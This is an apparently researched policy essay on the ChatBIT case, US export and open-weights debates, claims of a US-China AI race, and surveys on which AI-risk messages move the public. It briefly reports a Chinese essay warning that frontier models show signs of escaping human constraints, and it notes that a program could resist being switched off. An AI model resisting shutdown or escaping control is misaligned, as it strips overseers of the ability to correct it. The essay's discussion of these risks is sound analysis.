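The benefits of openness are hard to quantify, and the ChatBIT case provides no evidence about them. Some of these benefits would also be military, since the contractors in Clegg's announcement were using Llama much as Zhang and colleagues had.

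### Who used the case

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party drew attention on X to the Reuters story. McCaul, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited it in support of the ENFORCE Act, a bill to put export controls on AI systems. The bill did not become law.

Meyer describes an odd consequence of McCaul's remedy. American export rules can cover open-source encryption software, but not if its developers publish it without restricting redistribution. If the government treated AI the same way, a licence that restricts use, like Meta's, might bring a model closer to export control than a licence with no restrictions.

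Journalists connected the story with AI regulation. The Decoder mentioned the Gladstone report's proposal to stop publishing weights. In GZERO's *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*, Nover thought the case might help regulators crack down on open models the next time they tried to pass AI rules. The Pentagon said only that open models had benefits and drawbacks and that it would keep watching what competitors could do. William Hannas of Georgetown University's CSET saw little point in trying to keep China out of the "cookie jar", because Chinese and American scientists worked together so much.

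AI safety groups seem to have played little part in the reporting or the political response. Reuters quoted two specialists on China, two people from Meta and a Pentagon spokesman, and the politicians who took up the story were known for their views on China. Some safety advocates had called for limits on open weights months earlier, so the story suited them. But it was about an army's mediocre office assistant, while they feared engineered pathogens and systems that nobody can control.

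The remedies also differ. An export rule is meant to keep a model out of China, so it would not stop an American company from building a dangerous system and keeping it in the United States. A safety test before release would apply whoever the customers were.

### From Llama in China to Kimi in America

Within a year, Congress had begun to worry about Americans using Chinese open models. In June 2025 the Select Committee proposed the No Adversarial AI Act to stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from China and other adversaries. The Washington Times (2025) reported support from senators of both parties.

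In April 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, began investigating American companies that build on Chinese models. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as suppliers of those models. The two chairmen wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and in July to DoorDash.

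The chairmen gave a fair account of why companies choose Chinese models. In their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they listed good performance, low cost, the freedom to customise and less dependence on a few closed suppliers. They wanted federal policy to scrutinise the use of Chinese models and to strengthen the "availability, security, and competitiveness of American open-weight alternatives". In 2024 the Select Committee that Moolenaar chairs had publicised the Chinese army's use of an American open model.

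Companies were making the same case. Microsoft's letter of 24 July 2026 has more than 200 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, but not Anthropic. They never mention China by name, but argue that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem and that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas. They also say that defending against hackers requires models as capable as the ones the hackers use. DoorDash signed the letter about a week before the chairmen announced that they had written to the company.

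Amazon released its open model Ergo on 1 December 2026. In its announcement, the company stressed speed, price and customers' control over their own systems. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) also presented the model as a new option for businesses, with trade-offs in performance and licensing. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (2026) described the release as part of a heated "US tech race with China".

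Ergo is the best American open model on all seven coding tests that Amazon (2026) reports. But the company's own table also shows that the best open models are now largely Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any open model on eight of the nine public tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 63.3 to Ergo's 46.2. Ergo came first on Amazon's three internal tests.

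Amazon's open-weights model, Ergo, gives the Chinese army very little, because an officer who wants a capable open model already has Kimi. Ergo should still be alarming by the reasoning that people applied to ChatBIT, since the PLA can download it and Amazon, like Meta, relies on an acceptable use policy. Paul (2026) reports in *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model built for “real-world work”* that anyone who follows the policy may modify and redistribute the model. Ergo may offer the army some gain in efficiency. Amazon says that Ergo finished its coding tasks in about two-thirds of the time Kimi took, for about 10% less money, and a country short of chips would value a model that needs fewer of them. But those figures come from Amazon's own tests, and Ergo might not run as well on Huawei's chips.

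### What remains of the argument

The case against publishing weights still holds for models that are clearly ahead of anything China has. McCaul was worried about Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model known for its hacking skills, and in July 2026 members of both committees took part in a war game about what would happen if China obtained a model as capable. If Anthropic published Mythos's weights, the PLA would have them that day. Anthropic is not proposing to publish them, and the argument supports its caution, but it does not justify a general rule against open weights because most open models are well behind the leading ones.

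Keeping models closed also protects them less than it seems to. In July 2026 the White House's science adviser said Moonshot might have used a covert platform to distill American models on a large scale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a bill against the practice, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to the House Select Committee on China. If Moonshot did this, some of the ability of China's best open model came from closed American models and then became available to everyone.

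Terrorists and criminals pose a different danger from China's army because they cannot train a frontier model themselves and depend on what others publish. In their July announcement, the chairmen called for stronger American open models and also reported government-backed research showing that extremists increasingly use "uncensored" models with the safeguards removed. But an American ban would not keep weights away from these people as long as they could download Kimi.

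For such a ban to work, the United States would need China to restrict Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba as well. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary by Annemarie Mugisa Acen published by RSIS, at a university in Singapore, draws a similar conclusion from the ChatBIT case and calls for international rules on military uses of open models. Acen suggests starting with voluntary disclosure and a system for spotting suspicious uses early, because she doubts governments could fully enforce a binding agreement. Those steps might reveal another ChatBIT sooner, but its developers would still have the weights.

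## Did arguments about China feed the race that advocates feared?

AI safety groups had little to do with the alarm over ChatBIT, but by the end of 2024 several of them were using China as an argument themselves. Some of their colleagues feared that officials would distort the argument into a reason to race. But companies, generals and politicians had been talking about China for years, so it is hard to tell how much the advocates added.

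### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Political scientists call the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in 1998. Someone with authority declares that something valuable, usually the state, will not survive unless leaders act. If the people whose consent matters agree, leaders can do what ordinary politics would not allow. The size of the danger does not decide whether this happens. Road accidents kill far more Americans than terrorists do, but the US government detained terrorism suspects without trial at Guantánamo Bay and took no comparable measures against dangerous drivers.

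In 2023 the political scientist Nathan Sears applied the theory to dangers that threaten everyone, from atomic weapons in the 1940s to climate change and AI. In each case some people argued for protecting humanity through restraint and shared rules, while others argued for protecting the nation by getting ahead of rivals. Sears found that when the great powers adopted the national argument, they usually failed to deal with the common danger. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but neither it nor the Soviet Union would give up the bomb on the other's terms, and an arms race followed. Governments did better with the hole in the ozone layer.

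The pattern is suggestive, but Sears counts a case as a failure partly because governments did not reduce the danger, so some of the link is true by definition. Distrust could also explain the pattern, since governments that fear each other will talk about national survival and refuse to sign treaties. National interest sometimes helps. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lasted partly because it suited the countries that already had nuclear weapons.

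One critic used Sears's distinction to attack Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, counting 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". The essay uses "existential" seven times, three of them to describe the race with China and only one clearly to mean the risk that AI poses to humanity. Counting words is a crude method, and Aschenbrenner did warn that a failure to control superintelligence could be catastrophic. The critic made a better point about his plan, which was for the United States to build a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Once officials believe that the country's survival depends on the lead, they will find it very hard to give any of it up.

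Aschenbrenner's defenders replied that a worldwide agreement was not available, and that national security officials were among the few people a Republican government might listen to about AI risk.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made almost exactly the declaration that the critics feared. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its twelve members, all of whom voted to approve the report.

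The commissioners wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also asked the defence secretary to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before any others. The Pentagon normally keeps this rating for a few programmes such as nuclear missiles. The proposal therefore had all the parts that securitisation theory describes: the commissioners declared the threat, Congress was the audience, and the exceptional measure was making manufacturers put AI orders first.

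Their own findings about AI were less alarming. They judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, but that China was catching up fast.

The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the recommendation the same day in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong 2024). Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

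Lovely also found that the commissioners had called OpenAI "a closed model" and referred to a product named ChatGPT-3, which never existed. They defined AGI both as a system as good as humans at everything and as one that surpasses the best of them, so it is unclear what the programme would have had to achieve. Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that it had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

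Lovely did not claim to know that China was not racing. The commission receives classified briefings and can send Congress a classified annex, so its public report may not contain everything its members knew. But Helberg said publicly that China was racing, and he had not answered Lovely's request for evidence when the article came out.

### The commissioners' reasoning

Michael Kuiken, who proposed the programme, argued differently. He told Axios (2025) that he had urged his fellow commissioners to assume China might surprise them at any time, and not to expect the intelligence agencies to warn them. On this view, the United States should race even without proof that China is racing, because the consequences of being wrong are too serious. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 seemed to support him, although it showed what one efficient company could do and did not reveal a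 government programme to build AGI.

If Kuiken's argument is right, Lovely's search for evidence hardly matters. But by the same reasoning, a Chinese official should assume that the Americans may be racing, and would have better grounds than Kuiken, since an American commission had published a plan to race.

When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken said there were "definitely risks along the way" and that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. His answer compares American and Chinese control of the technology, which doesn't help to decide whether to build a system that nobody can control.

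The writer Gwern raised another problem in a comment that Lovely added to the article. If the United States reached AGI a year before China, its rivals would know that it was possible and start their own programmes. The United States would then have to sabotage them, attack them or let them catch up. The commissioners had not said which they preferred.

### Was China racing?

The strongest evidence that China wasn't racing to build AGI comes from what its government has written and paid for. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper that its author was writing with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, points out that China's main AI plan, the AI Plus programme of August 2025, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The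 government also had not gathered the country's scarce computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would need.

Translation has added to the confusion. The Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" is closer to "general-purpose AI", according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the commission that had called for a Manhattan Project for AI. In Chinese documents, the term means broadly capable systems that need not match the human mind.

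Luong also compares the two countries' investment. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google would spend at least $350 billion in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's big cloud companies, though Bank of America put the Chinese figure as high as $98 billion. The largest Chinese training run that Luong lists for that year used about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, about 3% of what xAI used for Grok 4.

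Some evidence does suggest that China is interested in AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. The computer scientist Zhu Songchun runs a state-backed institute devoted to AGI, though he doubts that ever-larger language models will achieve it. Nobody knows what China would do with more chips, and Luong leaves open whether it chose its strategy or adapted to American export controls. It would therefore be rash to conclude that China has no interest in AGI because it has not tried to outspend American companies.

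China does compete in other ways. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models, which found that China has a deliberate, state-funded strategy of giving away open models to make other countries depend on them. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026), published the same month, reported that the commission thought export controls were keeping the Chinese military behind. A country can want customers and better weapons without trying to build superintelligence first. Helberg's 2024 claim went well beyond the public evidence, and the evidence since then has not supported it.

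### How companies used the race

American companies have cited competition with China to argue for many of the policies they wanted. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024 a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 advice to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and cited it to argue for faster building of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules.

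Senators were hearing the same argument while safety advocates were still talking about extinction. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes a theme of "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies promote the country's values and interests simply by doing their work. Witnesses including Sam Altman of OpenAI encouraged this belief.

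Companies that want more safety rules also used arguments about China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes submissions to the Trump administration from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which refer to China or to global competition. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia opposed such controls and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

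The evidence that companies used the China argument is stronger than the evidence that it worked. Governor Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing SB 1047. Palantir and Scale AI won large defence contracts while warning about China, but the Pentagon might have bought their products anyway.

Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The article discloses this and lists organisations the foundation has funded among those that spread the idea of a race. Its account of the safety movement's role is more credible because it embarrasses Transformer's main funder.

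### What came before 2024

Most of the race story is older than the safety movement's change of language.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | China publishes its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
| 2017 | Altman tells American intelligence officials that China has started an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to the New Yorker |
| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, calls for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
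| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness* |
| November 2024 | The US-China commission recommends its own Manhattan Project |

One official who looked into Altman's claim concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI was asking for billions of dollars in government funding at the time.

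The AI safety field was warning against talk of an AI "arms race" about six years before some of its members took it up. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records that such talk was growing, against the advice of the experts it surveys, and gives Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI would lead the world as the typical example. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) warned that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely, even if the race exists only as a story.

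### What can be traced to safety advocates

People from the safety movement were working on China policy long before 2024, so the dates alone don't clear the advocates of blame. According to a Wired investigation that Transformer cites, much of the work on the 2022 chip controls goes back to a few people who had overlapped at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and in the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked for Schmidt's commission. Open Philanthropy funded CSET and also RAND, which Matheny went on to lead.

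This doesn't show that worries about superintelligence led to the controls. The government's stated purpose was to slow China's military modernisation, and many officials with no interest in AI safety supported that. Still, some members of the movement now see the controls as a mistake, because the controls showed China that the United States regarded it as an enemy in AI.

Safety researchers probably contributed more through their ideas. After ChatGPT came out, some of Biden's advisers came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had popularised that phrase in a 2014 book on the dangers of superintelligence. He meant it as a warning, but an official could easily read it as a reason to get AGI first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios article saying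 that reporters' private conversations with Biden's senior officials always came back to China.

The next administration provided a rough test of how much these ideas mattered. Several of President Trump's advisers rejected them, and one, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". They still talked about a race with China, but redefined victory as getting the rest of the world to use American technology, which gave them a reason to sell more chips abroad. So people can talk about a race with China without using safety researchers' ideas. Those ideas mattered for the narrower belief that the race has a single finishing line, AGI, a belief central to the commission's recommendation.

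*Situational Awareness* could plausibly have influenced the commissioners' proposal, but the evidence is thin. Ivanka Trump shared the essay online in September 2024, and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI later credited it with persuading government offices to take AGI seriously. The commissioners finished their report about four months after the essay appeared, and their proposal resembles the government AGI project that Aschenbrenner had predicted. But Kuiken told Axios that the idea was his own, and he mentioned neither Aschenbrenner nor any safety group in the published interview. He may have read the essay, which seems to have circulated widely in Washington, or reached the same conclusion from the same news.

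The answer depends largely on who counts as an advocate. Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement but also called for democracies to gain a military advantage through AI, and Transformer treats him as a central promoter of the race. The safety movement bears considerable responsibility if it includes Anthropic, but little if it means groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which opposed the race throughout.

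### The charge that safety talk lowered military standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that companies and AI safety groups have made it easier for armed forces to adopt unsafe systems. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies.

Their argument starts with nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project, later developed methods for deciding how much risk from a technology the public should accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of ordinary life. He thought engineers should calculate the risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept. American military engineers still work to similar standards, which require them to remove hazards where they can and reduce the rest.

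According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies and safety groups have borrowed engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and use them more loosely. A general or a minister may hear that a model has passed its safety tests and assume that it meets the older engineering standard. The benefit of winning the supposed race with China then seems so large that almost any risk looks acceptable, and the people selling the system decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West think hurried adoption could leave the United States worse off than moving slowly, since China could exploit weaknesses in the systems.

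The point about vocabulary is persuasive, because a test of whether a chatbot helps people make weapons reveals very little about whether it can safely pick targets. But Khlaaf and West spread the blame too widely. "AI safety" covers companies that sell to the Pentagon as well as the Future of Life Institute, which wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Many researchers would also reply that traditional methods require engineers to specify what a system is for, which is hard for a general-purpose model. Khlaaf and West would answer that this is a good reason to keep such models out of weapons.

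### The case for cooperation

Two days after Ivanka Trump shared Aschenbrenner's essay, the Future of Life Institute's policy director replied to it in *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024). Brakel argued that nobody can win a race to build something uncontrollable, an argument that Max Tegmark, the institute's head, later used against Amodei. Brakel thought even a controllable system would be dangerous to pursue, because China and Russia would probably attack rather than let the United States gain permanent dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues later based their deterrence strategy on much the same fear, but Brakel wanted governments to agree on limits instead of threatening each other's data centres.

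Brakel accepted that cooperation would be foolish if China meant to race regardless, so the case for cooperation depended on signs that China did not intend to. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to open a channel for talks on AI. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, had warned that reckless development could threaten humanity, and Xi sent him a letter of praise in 2024. Brakel also named two prominent opponents of restraint, Zhu Songchun and the science minister, Yin Hejun.

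In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

American talk of a race may be making life harder for Chinese people who argue for AI safety guardrails. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made it very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. That is only one remark, but it fits the mechanism Sears would expect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk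 of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and warns that China may feel compelled to join if the story takes hold.

The Qiushi essay does not prove that China would accept limits. The government gives up nothing by publishing a warning in a party journal, and China has far fewer chips, so it would gain from any rule that slowed the United States. American officials could learn more by proposing limits that require each country to allow inspections by the other.

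## Which messages about AI risk move the public?

Advocates who stopped talking about extinction in 2024 mostly relied on their own sense of what people would listen to. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, later set out to test such guesses. In its funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, the group wrote that "virtually no empirical research exists" on how to mobilise people around AI governance.

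Several teams have published tests and opinion surveys, most of which measured whether people liked a message or worried more after reading it. A few measured whether people acted, and none measured the effect on legislators. These differences matter because people may like a message without acting on it, and public action may still not change a legislator's mind.

### What Americans found most compelling

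For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They tested no messages about China, or about deepfakes, on which several safety groups had campaigned the year before. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person did this fifteen times, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

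Researchers call this method best-worst scaling, or maximum difference scaling. They use it because people who rate messages one by one tend to give nearly all of them high marks. The simplest score for a message is the number of people who chose it as best minus the number who chose it as worst, all divided by the number who saw it.

| Message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
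| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +0.35 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −0.35 |

The scores add up to zero because everyone who picks a best message also picks a worst one. They show how the messages compare with each other, but not how persuasive any of them is. All 100 people might have found the extinction message moving and the other three more so. One message would also have scored highest even if none of the four had moved anyone.

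In the real survey, messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children came next, and the three of them differed least from one another. Messages about weapons scored modestly. Respondents more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk came last.

People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, and those aged 25 to 34 to messages about inequality. Weapons messages did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that existential risk was the weakest theme in every group, but in their results it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds and second worst in some other groups.

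Three messages are too few to measure a theme reliably. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, in which the speaker found AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have averaged about zero. Better wording might also have raised the average for existential risk, but that theme did badly in nearly every group, so wording probably wasn't its only problem.

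People may find messages about jobs compelling but do little in response. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their work but seldom connected it with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

All four researchers work in advocacy, communications or policy. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI safety. The other two are at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. All four say warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, so the result went against their own experience. But it also supports the kind of campaign Seismic favours, so other teams should repeat the test with messages they did not write.

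### Why extinction might fail to persuade

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself sounds unrealistic. And they engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives.

The researchers acknowledge that they have no experiment showing that any of this applies to AI. The explanation about death also fits their results poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction remind people of death too, and those did better. In the focus groups, people repeatedly brought up the suicides of two teenagers who had used chatbots. The idea that people respond to what they can picture happening to them fits better, and would explain why messages about jobs and children did well.

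Google searches show a similar pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out, but were very low even then. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches for "AI suicide" after news coverage of Adam Raine's death. But search data mostly follow the news, and the researchers call this evidence illustrative.

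A hypothetical danger can worry people if a vivid story shows what it would do to someone. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories that gave statistics. The story that raised the most concern was a hypothetical one about a nerve agent designed by AI.

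The researchers attributed the effect to vividness because readers rated the stories about individuals as more vivid. But they did not vary vividness separately, so something else about those stories may also have mattered. They measured concern rather than political action, such as writing to a senator.

Even the definition of AI can affect how people think about it. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) describes experiments in which the two most effective definitions helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and made them less likely to think of it as conscious. Advocates can use these definitions and still warn about loss of control, because a program can resist being switched off without feeling anything. But they would have to explain this, or the danger might sound silly to people who have just learned that AI finds patterns.

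### What British people were willing to do

Social Change Lab's trial, published in March 2026, came closer to measuring action. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder new to AI safety, summarises the results.

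On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers set the leading harm at 100 and scaled the others to match. If so, the 14 means that the extinction text had about a seventh of the effect of the environmental one, not that 14% of people were willing to act. For example, the scores would be 100 and 14 if reading about the environment raised willingness by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale and reading about extinction raised it by 0.07. They would be the same if the increases were 0.05 and 0.007, which would be too small to matter to a campaign.

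The trial also gave participants a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter signed it. This is better evidence than a stated intention, though signing is easy when someone has just read about a harm and the petition is in front of them. The figure covers everyone in the trial, so it does not show whether people who read about data centres signed more often than those who read about extinction.

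Social Change Lab planned eight groups in its proposal. If it kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people. With around 25% of them signing, the trial could reliably detect a difference between groups only if it was about eight percentage points or more.

The British and American results agree about extinction but not about much else.

| Theme | Trippenbach and colleagues: most compelling, United States | Social Change Lab: willingness to act, Britain |
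|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | Highest | 58 |
| Children or relationships | High (children) | 38 (relationships) |
| Weapons or warfare | Middling | Highest for concern, according to one newsletter |
| Extinction | Lowest | 14 |

The most reliable finding is that extinction ranks last, because two teams found this using different methods in different countries. Where jobs rank is much less certain. Messages about children also differ from messages about relationships, because adults who don't mind a stranger's romance with a chatbot may still be horrified by a child's.

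Events also affect the results. According to the LessWrong post, anger about children's safety rose sharply in participants' written answers the week the scandal over Grok's sexual images peaked. A survey in a different month might have produced a different order.

The newsletter in the table is The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026). Its academic editors reported that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern in Social Change Lab's research, and inferred from this that warfare was the most likely to prompt protest. The index casts doubt on that inference. People can worry most about autonomous weapons, which they have no obvious way to stop, and still be more willing to act against a data centre that needs planning permission from their council.

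Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. But making people angrier might not get a campaign more signatures, since people who already want to act may be angrier to begin with. Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2026) found in *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* that outrage predicted how widely petitions spread but not how many people signed them.

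### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested a version of Deborah Raji's 2023 objection. In survey experiments published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were still more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

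This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the dangers of AI. But Raji was talking about lawmakers, whose time is limited. A committee that holds more hearings on superintelligence has fewer left for facial recognition. The participants also answered soon after reading, so the experiments cannot show what years of such headlines would do.

The result also changes how to interpret the low scores for extinction messages. These messages make people worry more about catastrophe, but they seem to be much worse at persuading people to do anything about it.

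### Has concern about loss of control fallen?

Opinion surveys give conflicting answers, partly because two accounts of the same data disagree. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the foundation found that public concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern had held steady at around 60%, citing the same survey and a 2023 British government survey.

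The account of a steady 60% is more credible. Trippenbach and Scala work at the foundation and know its data. They were also arguing that years of extinction warnings had failed, so a fall by half would have been their best statistic, but they did not mention one. The LessWrong post also misdescribes their paper, attributing to it the idea that people need a hero or a victim to rescue, when the barrier in the paper is a lack of personal reference points.

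The lower figure may still be real but come from a different question. The foundation's paper describes only one round of interviews, so a two-year trend would probably have to compare it with someone else's poll. Small changes in wording can produce gaps of this size. If 24% of people say they are "very" concerned and 36% "fairly" concerned, one writer can correctly report 60% and another 24%. The steady 60% also comes from different polls, so it has the same weakness, but neither account is good evidence that concern has collapsed.

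More recent British polls suggest a slight rise in worry about AI in general. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports a June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults in which 52% saw more risks than benefits in AI, up from 48% in October 2023. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reports growing concern, after a week of public warnings about the technology. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that people worry most about privacy and trust, yet half the country uses AI every week.

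Few people treat AI as an urgent political issue. When the Seismic Foundation asked people to rank problems, respondents put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet when the survey raised specific effects of AI, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. The 70% of American voters who agreed in 2023 with the statement on extinction risk from AI probably didn't consider it an urgent political issue either.

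### Does the security framing work on the public?

Evidence on security messages is thinner than evidence on messages about jobs or extinction. In the American test, the theme of weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, ahead of extinction. The researchers thought that worries about world events had probably raised its score. The theme did best among Trump voters and older people, so it is useful to campaigners who need support from Republican legislators, but it would be a poor choice for a mass campaign aimed at the young.

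The nerve agent story suggests a more effective version of the same message. It is about misuse, the core of the security framing, but it describes one person's suffering rather than a threat to the nation. Advocates in Washington have tended to talk about adversaries, infrastructure and national leadership instead.

A message can also raise concern about AI while pushing people towards a policy its author would dislike. In a 2026 survey of nine countries, people who were more worried about AI gave more support to military AI. That term covers anything from logistics software to autonomous weapons, so they did not necessarily support autonomous weapons. The survey also doesn't show that worry causes the support, since seeing the world as dangerous may lead people both to worry about AI and to favour a strong army. Still, the finding gives reason to doubt that frightened people will ask for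 restraint. Some may ask for their own side to be better armed, as several of the American commissioners who worried about China did.

Among specific policies, at least one from the security agenda seems popular. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) lists six measures that the firm tested with the public:

- government testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- a duty on AI companies to report worrying incidents
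- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

In an earlier round of research, respondents supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Advocates may therefore not need to convince people of these risks before asking for a kill switch, and may lose little by mentioning them. However, the August test's wording favoured the measures by introducing them as necessary "in the absence of frontier companies taking safety seriously". Respondents might have been less supportive if they had also heard the industry's arguments about cost and China.

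### Why agreement seldom becomes action

People can misjudge which messages will move them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment in which researchers worked with the campaign group Extinction Rebellion to show Facebook advertisements for local climate events to more than 350,000 people in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some advertisements urged people to come, and others invited them politely. People had said a polite request would be more likely to persuade them, but the urgent version did better.

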